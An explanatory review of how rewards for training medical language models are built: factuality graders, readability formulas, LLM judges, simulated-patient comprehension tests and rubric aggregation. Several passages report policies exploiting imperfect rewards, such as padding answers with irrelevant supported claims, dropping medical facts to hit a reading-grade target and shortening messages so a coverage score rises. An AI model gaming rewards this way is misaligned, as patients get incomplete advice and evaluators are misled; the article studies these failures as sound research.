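A source can fully support a claim that is false. If a patient tells her doctor that she takes 5 mg of warfarin a day when her prescription is for 2.5 mg, a note that records 5 mg gets full precision. Adding a correct statement that nobody made in the consultation lowers the note's precision. This standard is reasonable for a note, which should record the consultation, but a patient who asks why she needs blood tests wants a true answer, and there is usually no document to check it against.

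A grader can then look for evidence elsewhere. It extracts each claim from the answer, searches textbooks, guidelines or the web, and asks a judge whether the results support the claim. This gives a precision score but not a recall score, because a medical library contains far more claims than any answer should cover. A common substitute is a target number of supported claims, K:

coverage = the smaller of 1 and (supported claims ÷ K)

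The choice of K can determine which answer scores higher. With K set at 7, the short warfarin answer would score 0.93 and the long one 0.88. With K at 10, the short answer would score 0.78 and the long one still 0.88. Any supported claim counts toward K, so an answer can reach K without mentioning bleeding.

An answer can also reach the target with true statements that have nothing to do with the question. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods for training models to be more factual. One of them, FactGRPO, rewards any claim that the evidence supports. In the rebuilt version, 36% of the model's biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

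When the researchers tested all five methods on the same Llama model, they found almost no significant improvements over the untrained model. Changing the evidence source, K or the judge affected the scores more than any training method did, so such a change could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the model. These results do not rule out larger gains, because the tests covered general knowledge rather than medicine, and the first attempt to reproduce FactGRPO used only a tenth of the published training.

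*G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores both support and relevance in a system that explains medical reports to patients. Its grader searches about 20,000 drug-label entries, 18,200 textbook passages and 16,000 guideline passages. A claim counts only if it is supported and is relevant to the patient's report or question. A model sets K, the target number of claims, for each case. A checklist reviewed by clinicians covers the specific points an answer needs, which a target number cannot do.

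Training with the full reward raised the precision of a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters from 93.5% to 96.6%. Precision reached only 94.3% when the grader judged claims without retrieved evidence, compared with 95.4% when training used no factual reward. This suggests that checking claims from memory may be worse than not checking them. The evidence for this is weak, though, because replacing the case-specific checklist with a fixed one also reduced precision, to 94.8%. In a blind comparison on 250 cases, three clinicians preferred the full system's answers to those of a model trained on a judge's overall score.

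G-CARL defines support generously. A claim passes if the evidence does not contradict it, or if there is no explicit evidence but the judge considers the claim established medical knowledge. The judge therefore relies on its memory again for claims outside the library. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model from a Chinese company, uses clearer categories. Its search agent searches authoritative medical sources until it has enough evidence, then labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

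Searching for every claim would be too slow during training, so the Baichuan system stores earlier verdicts and reuses them for claims with similar meanings. This eventually cut outside searches by about 85%, but it also caused errors when two claims differed only slightly in dosage. Such mistakes are dangerous with a drug such as warfarin, so the developers added a separate step to reduce them.

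Other designs make the factual requirement stricter or looser. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), the policy must cite retrieved evidence for each claim, and it gets credit for a correct answer only if the citations for each claim support that claim. This rule is meant to keep well-supported claims from offsetting fabricated ones. Both warfarin answers would fail this test. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a looser reward that checks only whether an answer contradicts the retrieved documents. Both answers could pass this check if their unsupported claims were merely absent from the documents.

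A verifier can also learn to search for evidence. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one to decide whether a solution to a medical question contains an error. It can search PubMed abstracts and textbooks several times, choosing each query based on what it has already found. Its reward depended on matching labels that marked whole solutions as correct or incorrect, and patient explanations lack labels of this kind.

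The researchers used the verifier to select answers, not to train a policy. Qwen2.5-7B answered each MedQA question up to 32 times, the verifier discarded solutions it judged wrong, and the remaining ones voted. Accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 66.4% for voting without the verifier and 61.0% for a single answer. Little of this gain came from search. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 69.6% with a verifier trained without search and 70.5% with one that could search. Exam questions mostly test established knowledge, which a model may already have learned, so search could matter more for recent treatments or rare diseases. Zhang and colleagues warn that their collection may have gaps in those areas and in regional guidelines, so a verifier that relies on it could reject advice that is correct where the patient lives.

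## Scoring clarity

An explanation can be correct, complete and clear to a nurse but still not help a patient who cannot follow it. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 36% of American adults had limited health literacy, meaning they had difficulty obtaining, understanding or using the information they needed to make health decisions.

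A "clear" explanation can mean one with short sentences, familiar words and a sensible order, or one whose advice a particular reader can afterwards explain and act on correctly. A patient on warfarin needs the second kind of clarity, but the first is much easier to score. A program can count words and syllables, an LLM judge can rate the text, or a real or simulated reader can take a test on the explanation's content.

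### Readability formulas

The best-known formula for a text's reading grade is Flesch–Kincaid:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a grade of 9.9. Splitting every sentence in half lowers the grade to 6.0, even if readers understand the text no better. The formula also ignores meaning. Answer A on warfarin has a grade of 3.2, and swapping "low" and "high" in its second sentence would reverse the medical facts without changing the grade. Deleting its sentence about signs of bleeding would lower the grade to 1.9.

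Syllables are a poor guide to how familiar a word is. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) points out that "ptosis", the medical term for a drooping eyelid, counts as easier than "congratulations". Formulas also can't tell whether a text explains its terms. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. One summary described acute respiratory distress syndrome as "a very serious lung disease". People gave the summary 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, while most of the formulas put it at college level or higher. Across all 60 summaries, Flesch–Kincaid correlated with the ratings at only 0.16. The best formula, Dale–Chall, which looks at how common the words are, reached 0.37.

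### Training on reading grade

A formula is cheap and always gives the same text the same score, which makes it tempting as a reward. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RepQA*, trained small models with GRPO on 36,060 public health questions that had no reference answers. Their reward was

reward = −(α × |grade − 6| + β × medical terms + γ × trivial)

Here "medical terms" is the percentage of words that appear on a list of 2,058 terms, "trivial" is 1 for an empty or pointless answer and 0 otherwise, and α, β and γ are weights. A term counts the same whether or not the answer explains it. A second version of the training, token-adapted GRPO, spread the reward unevenly over the answer's tokens according to where the medical terms were.

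To test whether the simpler answers still contained the facts, the researchers used 533 other questions with expert-reviewed answers. GPT-4.1 turned each into a multiple-choice question, and GPT-4o-mini had to choose the right option using the policy's answer as its source. The table shows the percentage of the 533 questions that GPT-4o-mini got right.

| Policy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
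| Original model | 75.6 | 84.6 |
| Original model, told to write at grade 6 without medical terms | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| After token-adapted GRPO | 71.1 | 79.5 |

Training made the answers simpler. On questions asking for advice, the reading grade of Qwen's answers fell from 7.9 to 5.3, and medical terms fell from 3.3% of its words to 0.9%. But both models lost about five points of accuracy. A plain instruction worked better for Llama, bringing its advice down to grade 5.2 with no loss of accuracy, but it reduced Qwen's accuracy more than training did.

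Llama's accuracy fell most on questions asking for advice, from 72.3% to 64.8%. These are the answers that patients are most likely to act on. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, a trained policy answering a question about cholesterol drugs named statins but covered the other classes in one vague sentence. The reward gave no credit for facts, so omitting them did not lower the score.

Plain language and accuracy can also conflict without any reinforcement learning. *FactPICO* (2024), an evaluation of plain-language summaries of medical evidence, found that GPT-4 and Llama-2 wrote simpler summaries than an older model, Alpaca, but added more false information. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* found that giving a model retrieved evidence nearly doubled the number of medical terms in its output and slightly raised its reading grade level.

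### Asking a judge

An LLM judge can detect whether a text explains its terms and gives enough background. Cachola and colleagues had five models rate the same 60 summaries, and the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.45 to 0.56. These correlations are much higher than any readability formula's, although even 0.56 accounts for less than a third of the variation in people's ratings. The figures come from the best of three prompts, which included an instruction not to use readability formulas.

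Agreement with clinicians looks worse. In *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026), eight language models explained hospital discharge plans to simulated patients, and an LLM judge rated the conversations from 1 to 5 for clarity and three other qualities. The judge and the physicians who checked it usually gave similar, high ratings. But they agreed much less on which conversations were better, with a correlation of only 0.28 between the judge and physicians and 0.21 between physicians. Clarity was one of the hardest qualities to rank them on. Under GRPO, rewards from a judge that gets the general level right but the order wrong would be mostly noise.

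A judge trained or prompted to match people's ratings could match them perfectly and still reward text that feels clear but that readers don't understand well. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people with no medical training answered questions about summaries of medical research and then rated the quality of each summary. The correlations between ratings and understanding were no larger than 0.08 in either direction. Many participants had perfect or nearly perfect test scores, and a sample of 50 could miss a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), an earlier crowdsourced experiment, found that readers understood human-written summaries better than machine-written ones, despite rating the two about equally.

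Explanations that improve understanding are not necessarily accurate either. Chan and colleagues' participants scored 9.03 on the test after reading an expert's summary and 9.83 after questioning a chatbot and then reading a summary based on their questions. Some of that gain may come from practice or extra time with the topic, since everyone read the experts' summaries first. In separate automated tests, the share of GPT-4o's explanatory claims supported by medical abstracts fell from 67% to 52% when the model was given a profile of the reader.

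### Comprehension as a reward

A comprehension test measures clarity using questions with known answers rather than opinions. Jang, Tran and colleagues used one to train NoteAid-Chatbot, which explains hospital discharge notes to patients. The chatbot is a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to suit mobile devices.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 10,000 fictional discharge notes, along with multiple-choice questions and a sample conversation for each. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on 8,000 of the conversations and used the remaining notes for reinforcement learning. In each training episode, the policy explained a note to GPT-4o-mini, which played the patient and then took the test. The reward was the share of questions it answered correctly:

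reward = correct answers ÷ questions

PPO updated the policy to raise that share. Nobody labelled an explanation as clear or unclear at any stage.

During this training the average message shrank from 169 tokens to 31. Jang, Tran and colleagues suggest that unnecessary information made the simulated patient more likely to answer wrongly, so the policy learned to leave it out. They describe clarity as a behaviour that emerged without explicit supervision. The reward has no explicit term for clarity, but the prompt for the fine-tuning conversations included instructions for the educator to avoid jargon and give simple explanations. Most of the improvement in reading grade came from fine-tuning on those conversations, which lowered the grade from 10.8 to 7.6. PPO then lowered it to 7.2.

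The paper also reports that PPO improved the coverage of medical topics, raising the score from 0.195 to 0.291. This score divides the number of topics in a message by the natural logarithm of its length in tokens. One topic in 169 tokens gives 0.195 and one topic in 31 tokens gives 0.291, so shorter messages can account for the entire rise. The trained chatbot was more concise, but it seems to have covered about one topic per message both before and after training.

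Some of the short messages are hard to read. One about infection ends "near-the-incised-area-sostaying-cautious-is-vital-right-now!?" Others contain errors. The chatbot asked one simulated patient why the note left out methotrexate, a drug the patient had supposedly taken before. The note had mentioned methadone, a different drug, but never methotrexate. GPT-4o-mini, playing the patient, replied that it thought it had stopped taking methotrexate because of side effects. A mistake like this lowers the policy's score only if a test question depends on it.

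The researchers then tested the chatbot with people. Thirteen students played patients, talked to an educator by text for 15 minutes without knowing whether it was human, and took a human-written comprehension test on a real discharge note.

| Educator | Students | Health literacy score | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 5 | 33.2 | 0.65 |
| NoteAid-Chatbot | 4 | 34.3 | 0.72 |
| Expert | 4 | 35.8 | 0.75 |

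The paper's abstract says the chatbot surpassed the non-experts, but its lead was less than one question per student on a test of 8 to 10 questions. The groups already ranked in the same order on health literacy before they started. No students talked to the fine-tuned model without PPO, so the experiment cannot show whether the comprehension reward helped real readers.

### Simulated and real patients

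A comprehension reward is useful only if the simulated patient misunderstands what real patients misunderstand. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication*, tested this by giving discharge summaries and questions to 96 people and to GPT-4, which played people with similar backgrounds. When told only the person's level of education, GPT-4 matched people's answers to factual questions 88% of the time for the more educated group and 72% for the less educated one. Random guessing would match 28%. The simulation was therefore less accurate for the readers likely to need the most help.

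GPT-4 also rated long documents easier than people did. About 30% of people rated a long, technical summary somewhat or extremely difficult, but GPT-4 never did. When asked whether there were activities or foods to avoid, people often chose "I don't know", while GPT-4 tended to choose "avoid strenuous exercise", which is plausible general advice. Ma and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may simulate patients better. But any capable model can process long passages without tiring and has a lot of medical knowledge, so it may fill in gaps that would confuse a patient.

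*DischargeBench*, which shares several authors with the NoteAid-Chatbot paper, tries to limit this problem. Its simulated patients have assigned levels of education and health literacy, and the researchers remove the case's diagnosis and treatments from the simulated patient's instructions before the test. Two emergency physicians talked to the simulated patients and agreed at least 91% of the time that the patients fitted their assigned traits. This shows that the patients were believable, but not that they misunderstood the same things real patients would. The simulated patient can also see the whole conversation while answering the questions, whereas a real patient would have to remember it.

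The benchmark is useful here because it applies all three ways of scoring clarity to the same conversations:

| Model | Reading grade | Judged clarity (1 to 5) | Simulated comprehension (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | at least 4.87 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.6 | at least 4.87 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10.3 | at least 4.87 | 0.59 |
| MedGemma-27B | 6.5 to 7.9 | about 4.8 or higher | 0.50 |
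| MedGemma-4B | 6.5 to 7.9 | 3.94 | 0.42 |

The two models that wrote the hardest text ranked second and third of eight in comprehension. Both MedGemma models met the usual target of grade 6 to 8 but scored lower. The top four models in the table were judged nearly equal in clarity, though their comprehension scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. Some of that range reflects how much of the discharge plan each model covered rather than how clearly it wrote. Comprehension also varied with the patient's personality. GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 with neutral patients and 0.53 with distrustful ones, mostly because the distrustful patients could not restate their diagnosis. *DischargeBench* has not yet compared any of these scores with what real patients learn.

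### The warfarin answers

The same disagreement appears with the two warfarin answers. Suppose B has a reading grade of 7, the judge again gives A 0.9 and B 0.8 for clarity, and each comprehension question is worth one point.

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading grade | 3.2 | 7 |
| Judged clarity | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Questions on the purpose of the test and the signs of bleeding | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
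| The same questions, for a reader who already knows the signs | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Added questions on diet and follow-up, for a reader who knows none of it | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The warfarin program's rule accepts any grade up to 8, so it treats the two answers as equal. The grade term in *RepQA*'s reward favours B, because B is one grade above the target of 6 and A is 2.8 grades below it. The judge favours A, but by a margin too small to trust.

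Only the comprehension test lowers B's score for leaving out the signs of bleeding, and only if the simulated patient cannot identify those signs without being told. GPT-4o-mini could probably identify black stools as needing urgent attention after reading either answer. Adding questions on diet and follow-up to the test puts B ahead, just as adding those points to the clinician's list did.

B loses its point in the first test because it omits something, though its sentences may be clear. A test of clarity alone would include only questions about what both answers cover, which here is the reason for the blood test, and both would probably pass. A comprehension reward would protect this patient only if a clinician included the question about bleeding and the developer checked that the simulated patient gets it wrong before reading the explanation.

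## Fixed criteria and criteria written for each question

The warfarin program mixes two kinds of criteria. Its checks for reading grade and clarity could apply to any answer for any patient, but the two points on the clinician's list apply only to this question. A general list can be reused for every prompt, while a clinician or language model has to write question-specific criteria each time, so they are worth writing only if training on them produces better policies.

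### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues compared fixed criteria with criteria written for each question in GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-7B. Half of their 20,000 medical prompts are requests for a diagnosis, so the set resembles exam cases more than patients' questions.

GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each prompt, using the question and a reference answer. It was instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria, each a single sentence that someone without medical training could check. It also labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake or omission). The rubrics had an average of 7.5 criteria.

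For the question about sodium bicarbonate, whose reference answer works out a full dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150, GPT-4o wrote these criteria:

| Criterion | Category | Weight from GPT-4o | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full dose | Essential | 5 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first 4 hours | Essential | 5 | 1.0 |
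| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 4 | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq | Important | 3 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | Important | 3 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit (the patient's shortage of alkali) | Optional | 2 | 0.3 |
| Does not mention the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 | 0.9 |

The last column applies when the reward is a weighted sum. An answer that argues for a different starting dose but satisfies everything else then scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives 150 mEq without explaining why the dose is partial scores 0.87. In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

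The pitfall is also confusing. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that satisfying them raises an answer's score, but a judge who took this one literally would reward an answer for leaving out the risks.

Mistakes in a question can become criteria, just as mistakes in a reference answer can. One question in the companion science dataset asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. Its rubric lists explaining the effect of immulcifiers as an important criterion, although the one-sentence reference answer does not mention them.

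### The fixed list

The fixed list had four equally weighted criteria. An answer should contain no factual errors, cover all essential parts of the question in enough detail, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs. The policy trained with this list did worse on HealthBench than those trained with question-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues argue that generic criteria miss what a particular prompt requires and how answers to it commonly fail, so the reward does not match real quality.

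The warfarin answers show how this could happen. Both are correct and helpful. If the judge marks answer A as incomplete and answer B as too long, each meets three of the four criteria and scores 0.75, so the pair gives GRPO no training signal. A judge that noticed B omits the signs of bleeding would mark it as incomplete too, but the criteria don't mention those signs.

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a criterion *constitutive* if it contains the knowledge needed to apply it, such as "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". A *presupposing* criterion, such as "gives a scientifically accurate explanation", leaves the judge to work out what is accurate. Four judges agreed with a fifth judge more often on constitutive criteria (an average kappa of 0.72) than on presupposing ones (0.61), though the 0.61 comes from only 59 verdicts. A list of criteria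 that has to suit every question consists largely of presupposing ones.

This also makes the original comparison hard to interpret. The question-specific rubrics contained facts from the reference answers, while the judge with the fixed list had to rely on its own knowledge. Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra information rather than from having a separate list for each question.

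### The value of a reference answer

A second experiment separates these effects better. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained on 3,500 of the others, which already had physicians' rubrics. In every run in the table that used a rubric, the judge read the rubric and then gave a single rating.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4 |
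| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference | 35.9 |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric written without one raised the score by about 8 points. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points. Basing the rubric on a reference answer added another 3.9 points. Experts' answers were therefore much more useful as a source of criteria than as text for the policy to imitate.

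The model-written rubrics' lead of 1.1 points over the physicians' is too small to mean much. Another table in the paper gives 37.2% for what appears to be the same method, with the same rubric writer and training set, so repeating a run can apparently change the score by at least 1.1 points. Still, the physicians' rubrics had no advantage even on a test that uses physicians' rubrics.

This result still depends on experts, because clinicians also had to approve HealthBench's reference answers. The rubrics written without a reference are a better guide to what is possible with no labels. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the ones in the table. In a separate comparison of models that wrote rubrics without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, close to the physicians' result, while those from five other models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. Even rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter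 Qwen model, no larger than the policy, led to a score of 31.9%.

Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. They suggest this may be because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%.

A reference answer can be useful even if it doesn't come from an expert. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that criteria written from a question alone tend to be generic or to drift away from what answers contain. In their method, several models each write criteria while looking at a sample answer, and another step merges the lists. A model then compares two of the best answers and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. The resulting medical rubrics average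 more than 30 criteria.

Li and colleagues used this method to rewrite the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions. The HealthBench score of a policy based on Qwen3-14B rose from 47.7 with the original rubrics to 62.1 with the new ones, a much larger gain than any reference produced in the earlier experiment. But a policy trained on 30 criteria may score well partly because it learned to cover more topics, which HealthBench rewards.

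### Judges of different sizes

A question-specific rubric might let developers use a smaller, cheaper judge, because the rubric supplies medical knowledge the judge lacks. Gunjal and colleagues first tested this without training a policy. They took about 3,000 physician-approved answers and had o3 make a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning. Judges then rated every answer separately. Every judge gave the better answer the higher rating more often with a rubric, and the smaller judges improved most. The test probably favoured rubrics based on references, because the reference for each HealthBench prompt was presumably the same approved answer the judge was supposed to rate higher.

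They then trained a policy with each judge. These are the policies' scores in per cent:

| Judge | Plain rating | Rating with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 22.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 |

The rubric helped the smallest judge a great deal but barely helped the 14-billion-parameter judge. The paper concludes that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but the range of scores across judges shrank only from 3.4 points to 2.9. The benefit also varied between experiments. With GPT-4o-mini, the rubric raised the score by about 10% in this comparison, by up to 31% in the paper's main results, and by about 50% when the training prompts came from HealthBench.

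### Adding general criteria one at a time

A later experiment appears to reverse the result. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench conversations using the same 13 criteria for every prompt, and reported larger gains than with question-specific rubrics.

Ordinary rubric training scores each answer individually, but their method compares every pair in a group of eight answers, one criterion at a time. The judge is an unchanging copy of the original Qwen3-4B. An answer's reward for a criterion is the share of the other seven answers that it beats. The average reward is therefore always one half, so the rewards cannot all drift toward the maximum as the policy improves. Each prompt requires 28 comparisons per criterion.

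Training also begins with a single criterion and adds another every 50 steps. The newest criterion always has half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so when the thirteenth is added, each of the other twelve counts for about 4% of the reward. Motwani and colleagues chose this schedule after experiments in story writing. Policies trained on one criterion kept improving on it, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter much, since three random orders worked at least as well for stories as the planned one.

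| Training method | Gain on full HealthBench (%) | Gain on consensus subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "RaR" baseline | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Question-specific rubrics | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| Criteria added gradually, answers scored individually | 13.4 | 23.9 |
| Criteria added gradually, answers compared in pairs | 14.6 | 25.4 |

The paper does not say which criteria the baseline named after *Rubrics as Rewards* used on HealthBench, but they were probably the same 13, applied all at once. If so, the table is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' findings, because an ordinary fixed list gained less than question-specific rubrics on both tests. Adding the criteria gradually then made up the difference on the full benchmark. The remaining lead of 14.6% to 13.5% is small, and it disappears when the judge scores answers individually.

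The 13 criteria are also far more detailed than Gunjal and colleagues' four. The first five cover factual correctness, avoiding harmful advice, not inventing clinical details, following instructions and completeness. The other eight cover specific advice, appropriate uncertainty, the user's circumstances, urgency, alternative diagnoses, side effects, follow-up, and clarity for the particular reader. An answer meets the follow-up criterion if it states which symptoms to watch for and when to seek further care. This criterion would favour answer A on warfarin, although nobody wrote it specifically for warfarin.

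Motwani and colleagues based these criteria partly on HealthBench's own rubrics, which gave the list an advantage on the test. The list covers urgency, uncertainty and context, which is close to what the consensus subset's 34 shared criteria measure. That may explain the much larger lead on that subset.

The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Gunjal and colleagues showed that four criteria suitable for any subject were a poor reward for medical answers, while Motwani and colleagues showed that a detailed medical list can match question-specific rubrics if training introduces it gradually. Neither group tried introducing question-specific criteria gradually, which might have helped too.

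### Choosing from a shared list

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), another source for the 13 criteria, selects from a fixed set of criteria for each prompt. Yang and colleagues grouped HealthBench criteria by meaning and, with experts' help, reduced them to 29 reusable ones. For example, a requirement to copy a patient's details accurately and a ban on inventing laboratory results both became a rule against unsupported claims. For each prompt, a language model rates the relevance of all 29 criteria on a five-point scale, and only the most relevant count toward the reward.

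Yang and colleagues report that their results were competitive with those from physicians' question-specific rubrics, and that using all 29 criteria for every prompt hurt training. The experts' work no longer grows with the number of questions. But a shared rule can only require the judge to check for urgent warning signs, without specifying that black stools are one of them.

General and question-specific criteria can also work together. On a private test of 200 shopping conversations, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of replies that scored at least 4 for helpfulness. The share was 38.7% after training with verifiable rewards, 47.8% with general criteria added, and 65.0% with question-specific criteria added instead. With both kinds it was 63.4%, so adding general criteria to question-specific ones did not make replies more helpful. It did largely fix side effects of the question-specific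 criteria, such as duplicate recommendations and invented product numbers. A rule against inventing product numbers applies to every reply, but people writing criteria for a single request are unlikely to include it.

### Criteria that change during training

A rubric written before training can stop being useful as the policy improves, because criteria that every answer meets no longer affect the update and the policy may start making mistakes that nobody anticipated.

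Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria during training. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version, one pair at a time. It lists differences the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria, and a further step removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones.

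One of their examples is a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that only requires an answer to mention limewater turning milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. The original rubric scores them equally, but comparing them could produce a criterion that separates them.

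The method would work for the warfarin answers, because A lists the signs of bleeding and B does not. If neither did, o3-mini could not add the criterion, since its instructions allow only requirements based on one of the two answers. The omission would matter little in the short run, because GRPO would have no answer listing the signs to reinforce.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 general prompts and tested it on other prompts with human-written rubrics:

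| Rubric used in training | Score on held-out rubrics | Win rate on AlpacaEval (%) | Same, adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Written by a model | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Written by people | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Written by people, plus general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Written by people, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
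| Written by people, plus criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

New criteria helped, but on the held-out rubrics, criteria based on single answers did almost as well as criteria based on pairs. Pairs had a clearer advantage on AlpacaEval, a general test that compares a model's answers with those of another model. Adjusting for length removes most of that advantage, which suggests that judges preferred the answers partly because they were longer. The general criteria lowered two of the three scores here but raised most of the scores in the paper's other tests.

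Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the total weight of the missing criteria limits how much an incomplete rubric can affect the direction of training, so adding the right criteria lowers that limit. The proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are sound, so it doesn't cover the case where o3-mini adds a bad one.

In *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the rubric writer learns too. The policy and the writer share one base model, with a small set of separately trained weights for each. At every step, the policy writes several answers, the writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer against every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equal parts:

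- how widely it spreads the answers' scores
- how much its criteria differ from one another
- how closely it resembles the physicians' rubric
- how much the answers improve, by the physicians' rubric, when the policy revises them with its help

A second version drops the physicians' rubrics by removing the third part and measuring the improvement in the fourth with the writer's own rubric. The table shows the average percentage of available points that Qwen3-4B earned on HealthBench's hard conversations and on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, which were not used in training.

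| Training | HealthBench Hard | Gunjal and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.8 | 45.7 |
| Physicians' rubrics, unchanged | 27.8 | 42.2 |
| Changing rubrics, guided by physicians' | 36.6 | 60.5 |
| Changing rubrics, no physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 |

Ding and colleagues present the last row as evidence that a policy and a rubric writer can improve each other without outside supervision. The two did improve on HealthBench, but on the unfamiliar questions the trained policy scored well below the untrained model. A rubric writer rewarded for spreading out scores can choose any feature that varies between answers, whether or not it matters to a patient. Ding and colleagues warn that the two models may reinforce each other's biases.

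The results are also unstable, and each experiment ran only once. When Ding and colleagues tested Rezaei and colleagues' method, it scored 8.0 on HealthBench Hard with the 4-billion-parameter model and 37.7 with the 8-billion-parameter model. An untrained rubric writer still produced a better policy than the physicians' rubrics did, so not all of the gain comes from changing the criteria.

### Vague questions

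Some questions are too vague for a precise rubric. QUBRIC's main example is "how much testosterone level are safe in mens". A safe level depends on the man's age, his health and whether he takes testosterone, none of which the question mentions. A rubric writer can list every possibility or fall back on general criteria.

Narrowing the question can also make every sampled answer fail. When Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite the question without further guidance, the new version asked for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. The new rubric required an exact figure and an attribution to that guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO would have had no differences in reward to learn from.

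Their own method first collects the main points from several strong models' answers, then builds a case around one or two of them. The testosterone question became one about an Olympic powerlifter with a morning level of 1,450 ng/dL, as seen by a sports medicine consultant. The criteria now included ruling out natural causes and checking for testosterone from outside the body. Ten of the 13 criteria separated the four answers. A final filter keeps only questions that the policy already passes 20% to 50% of the time.

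The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 rewritten general questions, which raised its score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, from 71.0 to 76.5. Using rubrics for the original questions lowered the score to 68.6, and improving only the questions' wording lowered it to 67.1. Rewriting the questions as cases without the main points gave 73.6, so most of the difference came from making the questions specific.

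The rewritten testosterone question is easier to grade, but it differs from the one the man asked. A good reply to him might give a normal range and ask why he wants to know, and the powerlifter's case doesn't train the policy to do that. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed most on vague questions like his.

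## Combining criteria into one reward

An *aggregation* rule combines a judge's verdicts on separate criteria into one reward. Changing this rule can change which of two answers gets the higher reward, even when the criteria and verdicts stay the same.

### Three rules

The usual rule is the normalised weighted sum that HealthBench uses for its scores:

reward = sum of the points for criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

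Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. In what they call implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer one holistic rating from 1 to 10:

reward = rating ÷ 10

The judge then decides how much each criterion counts, and nobody can check whether it weighs them the same way in every answer.

A third rule sorts the criteria into groups, and a group counts only if the answer satisfies everything in it. Let q be 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and let W be the total weight of a group, ignoring minus signs:

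group verdict g = product of all the q in the group

reward = sum of (W × g) ÷ sum of W
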